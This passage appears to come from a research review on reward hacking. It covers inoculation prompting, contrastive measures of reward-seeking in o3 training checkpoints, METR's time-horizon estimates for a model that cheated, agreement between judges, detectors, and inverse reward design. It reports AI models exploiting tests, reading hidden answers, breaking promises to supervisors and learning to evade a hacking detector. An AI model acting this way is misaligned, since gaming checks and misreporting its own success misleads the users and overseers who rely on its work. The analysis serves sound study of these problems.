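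Unclear permissions can't have caused all of the hacking. Most models hacked more on harder versions of a game, where the permissions were the same. This is not decisive, because a model that believed it was allowed to open the files might also do so only when it was stuck. But some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, which is hard to explain as a misreading. Roth and colleagues also note that a model that hacks once almost always hacks again in later games, and they take this as a sign of intent. This seems weaker evidence, because nothing after the first hack suggested that the model had done anything wrong.

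### Permission to cheat during training

A developer can also change the instruction and leave the exploit as it is. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts ask for or permit the unwanted behaviour, and later prompts do not. Wichers and colleagues, who described the technique in October 2025, added instructions such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to the prompts for their flawed training examples. The models still learned to program, and once the instruction was removed, they cheated much less than models trained on the same examples with ordinary prompts. The researchers think this works because a model that already cheats on request hardly has to change to reproduce the examples, so training does little to make it cheat in general.

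In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result for reinforcement learning. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. When a system prompt presented cheating as acceptable during training, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by recognising the test inputs and returning the required outputs. All the training prompts mentioned these tricks. The prompts in the inoculated runs also gave permission to use them, for example with a statement that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour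 in this case.

Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misconduct in unrelated situations, such as whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a legal violation. Across five training runs, models that had learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Models that had learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

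They also tried giving the permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model began to speak well of hacking and to judge its own cheating more favourably. But when it then learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never seen the documents. At least for this model and this quantity of documents, permission worked when it was part of the instruction but not when it was taught as a general belief.

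A program that quits before its tests run is equally useless with or without permission, and a developer who wants working software would rather not reward it. Submitting one with permission is therefore still misspecified-reward exploitation, but it is not task gaming, because the model followed its prompt. Training on the same program can lead to very different later conduct depending on whether the model defied its instructions or followed them, which is a good reason to take the instructions in force seriously when judging a model.

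This doesn't show that the models understood permission as a person would. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that after inoculation, a prompt resembling the inoculation prompt could bring out misconduct worse than any in the training examples, even if the prompt was innocent or had the opposite meaning. A model that had learned only that cheating was allowed in training should not react this way, so inoculation may partly work by tying the misconduct to a cue. Their models learned from examples rather than rewards, and the effect was weaker, though still present, in conditions closer to reinforcement learning, where the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

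The benefit has also been hard to reproduce elsewhere. When Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's experiments with open models, the prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average rate of misalignment. The rates were low and the error bars wide, so they acknowledge that this result is weak evidence either way.

### When the grader and the user want different things

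In all these experiments, a model that passes the tests might be trying to please the user or to get a high score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates its outputs. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing models' beliefs about what the user wanted and what the grader rewarded. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

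They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature f of the code (say, double quotation marks) and users prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

R(grader wants f, users don't) − R(users want f, grader doesn't),

where R is the share of programs with feature f. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set the two against each other, because a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks may infer that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues repeated this with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with fictional European laws as a control. To combine features that start from different rates, they converted the rates to log-odds before subtracting.

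They applied the method to four stages of a training run for o3 that included no safety training. On average over 14 programming evaluations, models from later stages sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so they had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The shift toward the grader was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others.

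The same pattern appeared in a task that tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
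|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing did not make it less honest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, although the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership did not. A developer who saw only the 9% rate of broken promises might conclude that the model kept its promises because it valued honesty.

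These were intermediate versions of o3 rather than the released model, but they weaken the reply that reward-seeking models are hypothetical. They also support part of the objection that misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming can merge. Højmark and colleagues nonetheless distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking, since a model might learn a narrow trick, such as marking every difficult test to be skipped, without a general tendency to do what the grader prefers. They measured two models that others had trained to hack. With that training, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

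Even when a model seeks reward, the user and the developer have different complaints. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the user asks for an odd number, but data included with the request shows that the grader rewards even ones. The late o3 model gives an even number to satisfy the grader. The developer can complain that the reward favoured the wrong answer, and can fix it for the next model. The user's complaint is that they didn't get an odd number, and it would be the same if the model had miscounted.

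## How far do measured rates of hacking depend on the choice?

In June 2026 METR tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and got three very different answers from the same runs. METR reports a 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a human expert. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, so the result depended on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

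METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by "adopting strategies disallowed by the task". In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
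|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | — |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row.

### How a few runs move the estimate

The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, makes such a spread possible. An agent gets six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

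P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a human expert and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because P(success) is one half when t = h.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a 4-hour task and ten at a 16-hour task, with these results:

| Task | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
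| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 70% on the short task to 40% on the long one, and the curve crosses 50% at about 10 hours. If we discard the runs with cheating, the rate falls only from 78% to 67%, and the curve doesn't reach 50% until about 89 hours, far beyond the longest task. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% for both tasks, so the curve is flat and there is no horizon. Only five of the 20 runs involved cheating, but most were on the long task, where they have the greatest effect on the slope.

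Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The interval therefore extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out two of the figures and much of the interval around the third. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol probably wasn't far ahead of other models, relying instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

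Better data would narrow the intervals, but the three rules would still measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does tasks as set. It probably understates what the model could do honestly, since some of the runs with cheating might have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get the score by any means. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes that they would otherwise have gone like the other runs on the same task. That assumption is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck, and Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more on harder versions of a game.

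METR's standard rule seems the most sensible for a company deciding whether to give the model a job, because the company would have to throw away work that only appeared to succeed. But all three rules count a cheating run as a success if nobody flags it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review.

### What agreement between judges can show

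Someone has to decide which runs involve cheating, and researchers often test such decisions by having two judges label the same cases. The raw rate of agreement can mislead. If hacking is rare, two judges who almost always answer "no" will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge says "yes". A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

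Two language models judged the runs in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), where agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Three software engineers reviewed coding transcripts for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled a small model's attempts at programming problems, mostly with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and had a person check 305 of the labels. Two people labelled 120 items each for *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*.

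| Study | What the judges decided | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Is the run a hack? (all tasks) | 93.6% | 0.87 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Is the run a hack? (task with random labels) | 86.4% | 0.52 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Is there a hack? | — | 0.78 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | What type of hack is it? | — | 0.82 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Is there a shortcut? | 97.0% | 0.94 |
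| Jiang and colleagues | Which kind of shortcut is it? | 78.5% | — |
| *Prompt Optimization* | Does the response hack? (two settings) | — | 0.73, 1.00 |
| *Prompt Optimization* | Does the reasoning state the hack? (two settings) | — | 0.33, 0.44 |

The second row shows why the correction for chance agreement matters. One judge flagged 12% of those runs and the other flagged 21%. Judges flagging runs at random at those rates would agree about 72% of the time, so the observed 86% agreement is only about 14 points above chance.

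Most of the agreement figures on whether a hack occurred are high, but they measure whether people and models can apply a standard consistently, not whether the standard is right. The perfect kappa of 1.00, for example, comes from a word game in which a model links two words through a chain of common phrases. Under the prompt, the model must also criticise its own answer by listing as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. A response counts as a hack if it contains no unqualified self-criticism.

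The two annotators used the same rubric as the automated judge and agreed with each other on all 15 responses. Under this rubric, a model that found a valid chain and confidently said so would count as a reward hacker. The researchers call the instruction somewhat unnatural, and added it because the model was already overconfident without it. If the rubric had asked only whether the chain was valid, the annotators would have reached different verdicts, and they might have agreed just as often.

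The two low kappas are for judging whether a model's written reasoning reveals an intention to hack, which is often ambiguous. In one case, the user said the answer was A, and the model wrote that it needed to understand why. It eventually answered A without giving the user's opinion as its reason. These results depend heavily on the choice of judge. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Claude Opus 5, the two disagreed on 18% of the reasoning samples. The researchers estimate that the change would raise the share of hacks where the reasoning reveals the intention from 45% to about 75% for the most sycophantic group of models.

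Jiang and colleagues' 97% agreement also depends on their choice of reference objective, which others could dispute. They told their model that its only goal was to make the tests pass, "by any means necessary". The model could edit the tests in one version but not in the other, where the prompt said that printing the expected outputs would count as success. They still count these tricks as shortcuts because their reference objective is what the designer wants, a general solution that passes hidden tests.

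That choice is reasonable for Jiang and colleagues, who wanted many examples to train a detector, and they state it openly. But if the reference objective were the request itself, very few of these runs would count as hacks, because the prompt allowed what the model did. In the version with protected tests, removing the permission cut the share of runs with shortcuts from about 22% to 0.9%. In the other version, they removed only the phrase "by any means necessary", and the share went from 16.3% to 19.5%. Permission to edit the tests was apparently enough without that encouragement.

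The person who checked the 305 labels disagreed with nine of them. Five of those were for edits to the test file that the checker didn't consider shortcuts, so even here the disagreements were partly about what counts as a shortcut.

Agreement can also be higher in a study than in practice if the study drops the hardest cases. Deshpande and colleagues had Claude write transcripts illustrating 54 kinds of hack, and harmless ones for comparison. The engineers rejected about 19% of the transcripts, more often in subjective categories such as making code appear less complex than it is. The remaining transcripts are probably easier to agree about than transcripts from real use. The study's list of hacks also includes flooding code with comments and writing too much, which many programmers would call bad style.

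### Overfitting or hacking?

A model overfits when it matches particular data so closely that it does worse on new data. Most overfitting isn't hacking, but it produces much the same results, with a good score on the visible test and a poor one on the hidden test. Prasad and colleagues' study shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart.

Their agents had to predict a number or a label from 50 features. They could check their predictions against a public test set as often as they liked, and the researchers later scored the final submission on a hidden one. In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

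y = β·x + b_e + noise,

where x is the row's features and b_e is an offset that differs from entity to entity and has nothing to do with the features. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can estimate each offset by averaging that entity's values in the training data. The hidden test set contains only new entities, for which this doesn't work. Averaged over the two judges, 82.5% of the submissions on this task counted as reward hacking.

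Whether they deserve that label depends on what the predictions are for. A company forecasting next month's spending by its existing customers should use the offsets, because they capture what it knows about each person, but it can't use them to forecast spending by new customers. In half of the runs, the instructions were only to get the lowest error, with no mention of new entities, and the sample experiment log included averaging the target by group. An agent that took this approach may have been doing ordinary, competent statistics.

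This defence is much weaker for the other half of the runs, where the prompt stated that an improvement doesn't count if it depends on entity overlap, duplicated rows or leaked information. Across all three tasks, this statement lowered the hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the change came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose. So the charitable reading can't explain most of the behaviour, at least for agents other than GPT-5.4.

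What the agents wrote is mixed evidence about whether they thought their shortcuts were legitimate. Prasad and colleagues examined the 681 runs that both judges had flagged. In 43% of them, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method, as we would expect if it thought the method was legitimate. In 17%, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway.

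The judges' instructions further blur the line between hacking and overfitting. They define reward hacking to include cases in which "ordinary optimization" produces a submission that does well on the public test and badly on the hidden one, so an agent can be flagged without exploiting anything on purpose. But a small gap between the two scores is normal, because choosing the best of many attempts on a public test partly selects for luck. Around 70% of the submissions that the judges cleared also did worse on the hidden test, though flagged submissions had larger gaps. On the classification task, the median loss of accuracy was 25 percentage points for flagged submissions and half a point for the others.

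As Prasad and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't independently confirm the labels, because the judges saw the hidden scores before deciding. There is also no obvious threshold between half a point and 25 points at which overfitting becomes hacking. The judges agreed least on the classification task, where the labels are coin flips and any real gain over 50% on the public test has to come from overfitting. Their kappa there was only 0.52, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to the judges' different tolerances for noise.

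On the same task, the judges' instructions were lenient in another way. The rules allowed agents to use the public test labels only through the official scoring program, but agents frequently read the labels anyway and used them to compare models. The judges were told not to count this as hacking unless the final submission used the leak, and they flagged only 16.3% of the runs. A judge who treated the rules as part of the reference objective would have flagged more. Excluding this task raises the hacking rate across the study from 57.1% to 77.5%.

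A third language model, from a developer whose models were not among the agents, agreed with both judges more than 93% of the time. People agreed with the judges less often, but Prasad and colleagues collected only 31 human labels and deliberately concentrated on difficult cases. The human label differed in five of the 23 usable cases where the two judges agreed. This sample can't give a general error rate, but it shows that judges can share a mistake or a debatable standard.

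### Where suspicion begins

Many studies rate behaviour on a scale and then choose a cut-off. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, tested agents on 20 tasks that involved repairing faults in running software. A language model read each run and gave it a suspicion score between 0 and 1, which Fu and colleagues divided into three tiers:

- an attempt scores at least 0.3, which covers things like looking for solution files and mostly consists of actions that didn't affect the outcome;
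- an exploit scores at least 0.85, which usually means a strategy for passing the checks instead of making the repair;
- a successful exploit meets the threshold for an exploit and also passes the task.

The main judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was compared with three others. The table gives results for the 2,272 runs that all four judges scored.

| Judge | Score of at least 0.3 | Score of at least 0.85 |
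|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The measured rate of hacking in the same runs ranges from 0% to 68%, depending on the judge and the threshold. For GPT-6 Astra, the threshold matters more than the judge, and raising it to 0.85 lowers the measured rate by 65 percentage points.

The judges disagree less than the table suggests. Kappa between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is only 0.20, but their rankings of the runs have a correlation of 0.85. They largely agree about which runs are more suspicious, and disagree about how suspicious a run must be to deserve a flag. So a comparison between two agents under one judge is probably more trustworthy than either agent's measured rate. Fu and colleagues point out that these figures don't show which judge is more accurate.

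The sample may be skewed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score 696 of the 3,000 runs, which accounts for most of the missing runs. If runs with real exploits were more likely to trigger a refusal, all the figures in the table are too low.

A judge's verdict can also depend on whether it sees other transcripts. Deshpande and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to find hacks in their transcripts. Its detection score, which penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, was 45% when it read each transcript alone and 63% when it could compare several.

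Another threshold is whether the shortcut has to work. Jiang and colleagues call a shortcut a successful exploit if the program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones.

| Version | Runs | Any shortcut | Successful exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can edit the tests | 15,200 | 16.3% | 2.2% |
| Tests are protected | 25,352 | 21.6% | 17.3% |

If reward hacking means scoring well on the test and badly on the reference objective, only the last column counts. An agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another has gained nothing. But the larger figure, which includes failed attempts, is the better measure of what a model tends to do, since a failed attempt may succeed next time. The choice also changes which version looks worse. The two versions have fairly similar attempt rates, but the one with protected tests has about eight times the rate of successful exploits.

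The distinction between attempted and successful exploits matters for detectors. Jiang and colleagues trained several detectors only on successful exploits. In the version with editable tests, most of them did worse than chance at telling attempted shortcuts from honest work on the same problem, because they had learned to classify failed attempts as honest.

Even with a fixed definition, the measured rate of hacking depends on which runs researchers judge. Jiang and colleagues at first sent a run to the judge only if it had passed the visible tests or changed them, and only if the solution was longer than a minimum length. The rate for the version with editable tests was 10.6%. An audit then found that the length rule had excluded many agents that emptied the test file without writing any solution. Judging these cases as well raised the rate to 16.3%.

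### Testing a remedy by its own definition

To show that a remedy works, researchers have to count hacking before and after applying it. If they count it using the definition built into the remedy, a lower count may show little more than that the remedy was applied.

The word game is an example. In the prompt-optimisation study, one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to raise its reward, and some of the new instructions encourage hacking. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro delete the parts that did so. In one version they told it exactly which behaviour counted as the hack, and in another they only defined a hack generally, as a strategy that exploits a flaw in the evaluation instead of doing the task well.

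| Instructions for the word game | Hacking rate | True reward | Implied quality of the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 47.0% | 0.392 | 0.25 |
| After deletion, specific definition | 24.7% | 0.492 | 0.23 |
| After deletion, general definition | 43.4% | 0.412 | 0.26 |

With the specific definition, hacking nearly halves and the true reward rises, which looks like two pieces of good news. But the true reward is the average of two scores, one for the quality of the word chain and one for self-criticism. A response gets 1 for self-criticism if it isn't a hack and 0 if it is. On average, therefore,

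true reward = ½ × (quality + 1 − hacking rate).

The last column of the table shows quality calculated from this equation, and it hardly changes. The whole improvement in true reward comes from the lower hacking rate, so it isn't separate evidence that the answers got better. Someone who wanted good word chains and didn't care about self-criticism would see no benefit.

The general definition had little effect because Gemini hadn't seen that every user asks for criticism, and so didn't classify an instruction such as "Do NOT include critique" as a hack. In the study's two other settings, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. The experiment shows that people who know which behaviour they object to can remove it by editing written instructions, but it doesn't show, at least in the word game, that the method can find that behaviour for them.

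Jiang and colleagues tested a remedy that acts during training, and they had a better check. They trained a model on the reward

R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and ψ is a detector's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the program takes a shortcut. A shortcut that passes the tests and is certain to be detected earns 1 − λ, while an honest failure earns 0. The penalty therefore has to have a weight above 1 before honest failure becomes the better option. In one comparison with λ = 0.5, about 81% of passing programs still cheated, almost the same as with no penalty. With λ = 10, the best version of the detector reduced the share from 85.1% to 1.5%.

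GPT-5.4 labelled both the examples used to train the detector and the programs used to measure its success. The fall to 1.5% therefore shows, by itself, only that the model wrote fewer programs that GPT-5.4 labels as shortcuts. But Jiang and colleagues also ran the programs on hidden tests, which the detector never saw. The share of attempts that produced an honest program and passed these tests rose from 5.1% to 18.8%. This is much stronger evidence, because the designer wanted programs that work on new inputs.

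With the penalty, 30.8% of attempts passed the visible tests honestly, but only 18.8% passed the hidden ones too, so about two in five of the honest passes were wrong. Defining hacking purely by scores, as doing well on the visible tests and badly on the hidden ones, would put the remaining rate near 40% instead of 1.5%. Jiang and colleagues' definition seems better here, since writing a program with an ordinary bug isn't cheating, though a user who needs working code would care about both numbers.

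Another of their experiments shows that, without an outside check, the measured rate of cheating can be far too low. They replaced the detector with a simpler one based only on the words in the code, and the model learned to evade it, largely by leaving out comments. After 240 training steps, 46% of the passing programs in training were shortcuts again, but the simple detector scored 339 of the 344 shortcuts below 0.5. Judged by that detector, the remedy would have seemed to eliminate almost all cheating. A detector not used in this training flagged 96% of the same shortcuts.

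## Can the intended objective be written down or inferred before behaviour is judged?

The delivery company could avoid many of these disputes by settling the reference objective before anyone looks at the robot's behaviour. It could write the objective down, let others infer it from the training reward, or ask people to compare a few runs and infer it from their answers.

### The written reward as evidence

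*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the intended reward, not as its definition. The paper compares this to how people understand language. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Similarly, what we can infer from a written reward depends on what else the designer could have written and on the environments the designer had in mind.

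In their model, a reward is a weighted sum w·φ. Here φ counts the features of a run (for the delivery robot, its parcels, checkpoint entries and moves) and w holds their weights. A designer whose intended weights are w\* writes the weights w̃ for a training environment M. The main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training, as judged by the intended reward:

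P(w̃ | w\*, M) = exp(β · w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*).

φ̃ is the average feature count when the robot optimises w̃ in M, and β sets how reliably the designer picks good rewards. Z(w\*) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

P(w\* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M) · P(w\*).

Suppose the company trains its robot in a building where a one-way gate lets it enter the checkpoint only once. The robot would learn policy A, direct delivery, whether or not the company included the checkpoint bonus of 2 in the reward. With either reward, A is worth 8 to the company if it doesn't value visits and 10 if it values each visit at 2. The company is therefore equally likely to include the bonus under both hypotheses, so seeing it gives us no evidence about whether the company wants visits, and an earlier estimate of 50%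 should stay at 50%.

The company then moves the robot to a building with no gate, where it can shuttle in and out of the checkpoint.

| Policy | Worth if visits have no value | Worth if each visit is worth 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delivers in 10 moves | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| B: circles the checkpoint | −4 | 16 | −4 |
| C: stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: shuttles, then delivers | 6 | 18 | 6 |

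A robot that takes the written reward literally chooses D. So does one that maximises the average reward across the two hypotheses, since D averages 12 and A averages 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case by choosing the policy whose lowest score across the plausible rewards is highest, which here is A.

The inference would be very different if the company had trained the robot in the second building and kept the bonus. The bonus leads to D there, and a company that doesn't value visits would prefer A. With β = 1, it would write the bonus only 12% of the time, while a company that values visits would almost always write it. Seeing the bonus would therefore raise the probability that the company wants visits from 50% to 89%. The same bonus can be strong evidence or no evidence that the company wants visits, depending on which building the company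 trained the robot in.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world in which lava appears only after training. In one version, two sensors agreed about every type of terrain during training, but afterwards one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Robots that used the method went onto the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method worked less well when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

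Worst-case planning avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. Its choice also depends on where each reward's zero point is. If we score every policy relative to D, A is 2 better under one hypothesis and 8 worse under the other, so the worst-case rule picks D. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by scoring relative to average behaviour in training, which in this example means policy A.

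Later methods collect more evidence from designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment and treats them all as observations of one intended reward. If the delivery company left the bonus out of its reward for the second building, the probability that the company wants visits would fall below 0.1%. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) instead asks the designer to choose between reward functions, picking the questions that would be most informative. This method substantially outperformed the original one in new environments.

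### Do designers choose rewards that work in training?

In the lava experiments, the researchers set the training rewards themselves or drew them at random, without involving human designers. They acknowledged that real designers might make systematic errors that their model ignores. Booth and colleagues watched 30 experts design rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent, and their study is a useful test of whether designers make such errors.

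Each expert had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, while thinking aloud. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The food and water moved to new corners whenever the expert trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for every layout. The designers of the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus.

The best policy for 83% of the final rewards did the task as well as possible when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but this fell to 47% when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 of the 30 rewards therefore worked in an easy layout and failed in a hard one. Booth and colleagues point out that this supports the basic idea of inverse reward design. But 17% of the rewards failed even in the easy layouts, which is harder to reconcile with the assumption that designers choose rewards that work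 in training.

The experts' reasoning suggests why. Most (83%) chose numbers by rating how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that an agent adds up its rewards over time. One expert rated being hungry but not thirsty at 0.3 and being thirsty but not hungry at −0.35. The best policy under that reward is to keep drinking forever. Inverse reward design would treat the reward as evidence that the expert wanted the agent to drink, but the expert had only ranked the four situations. A better likelihood for this expert would start from the ranking rather than the behaviour the reward produces.

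Booth and colleagues also found that people fit rewards to a particular learning algorithm. In a first test, without the experts, they trained agents on 5,196 rewards with one algorithm, Q-learning, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger. They then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1. For 107 rewards that the experts had written, the correlations between pairs of four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One of these rewards scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Random variation between training runs also lowers such correlations, but the largest differences remained when they repeated those runs many more times.

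The researchers examined the choices of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward each expert had tried, using three standard algorithms. In 15 cases (68%), a rejected reward did much better than the final choice with at least one algorithm. This is a fairly lenient test of overfitting, since a rejected reward needed to win with only one of the three. Still, one expert dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

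This matters for inverse reward design because its likelihood includes a model of how the robot responds to a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a nearly optimal robot. If a designer added a bonus because one algorithm learned poorly without it, the bonus may be better evidence about the algorithm than about the goal. A bonus also isn't good evidence that the designer needed one, since 97% of the experts added shaping even though all the algorithms on offer could learn from a reward for the task alone.

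Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues similarly propose keeping a separate true reward for driving. Booth and colleagues' recommendation is easy to follow in the hungry and thirsty world, where the goal is a simple count, but they acknowledge that specifying the goal is difficult in many other settings.

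### Repairing a reward with comparisons

People who can't write down their objective may still recognise which of two runs is better. The method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written reward and learns a correction g for each move:

repaired reward = written reward + g.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current repaired reward, and people compare that policy's runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The method then fits g to all the comparisons so far.

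Many corrections would fit the same answers. If people prefer policy A to policy D, the method could raise A's reward or lower D's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties to influence which it does. One keeps g near zero on both runs when the written reward already ranks them as people do. The other keeps g near zero on the preferred run when the written reward ranks them wrongly, so the correction mostly lowers the worse run's reward. For the delivery robot, the correction should fall mainly on moves that only D makes, such as stepping back out of the checkpoint to enter it again. Both penalties weaken as answers accumulate, in case the real problem is that the written reward gives too little reward for something.

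The main guarantee for this version of the method is that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so each of its runs scores at least as high under that reward as any run of the reference policy. People have compared all of these pairs of runs, and the repaired reward matches their ranking of each pair, so they must also rank the policy's runs at least as high.

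This guarantee requires people to answer without error, to judge runs by how far each action falls short of the best one available, and to compare every possible pair of runs from the two policies. The experiments don't meet these conditions, because the simulated answers were noisy and based on total rewards. The guarantee rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, with the reference policy as the base, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting policy comes close to the best one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which the agent improves on the reference policy's choice but then never discovers the best one.

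The results were better than the guarantee requires. The researchers tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments, using 361 to 6,241 simulated comparisons per round. They ran it nine times in each environment and compared it with four other methods, some of which learned a reward from comparisons alone. From the second round of comparisons on, the repaired reward did at least as well as every alternative in all four environments. In every environment except traffic, it had a statistically significant lead over each alternative in at least one round.

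Learning a reward from scratch can produce the wrong one. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato world, one such method was rewarding the agent whenever it entered a square with a tomato, so the agent stayed on one square instead of watering the rest.

The written reward seems to contribute information, because the method no longer reached near-optimal performance in the tomato world when the researchers replaced that reward with a random neural network. Using a random reference policy made little difference. But a repaired reward can stop matching what people want if training continues. In the glucose environment, training a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than the repair process had eventually made the true return worse. The repair had apparently fitted the reward to a certain amount of training, much as the experts in Booth and colleagues' study had fitted their rewards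 to an algorithm.

### Why a written objective has gaps

Even a careful company that followed all this advice would miss something. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what to do and what to pay in every situation. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write one. The parties can't foresee everything, covering every case costs too much, and courts can't verify some things that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for similar reasons, and that the errors in them are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

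Human contracts leave things out but still work because the written terms are only part of the agreement. If a company pays someone to carry boxes across a room and a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it. The contract doesn't mention vases, but both sides understand that breaking things has a cost. A robot given only the written terms would knock the vase over. Adding a penalty for broken vases wouldn't fully solve this, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, most people wouldn't care about the vase.

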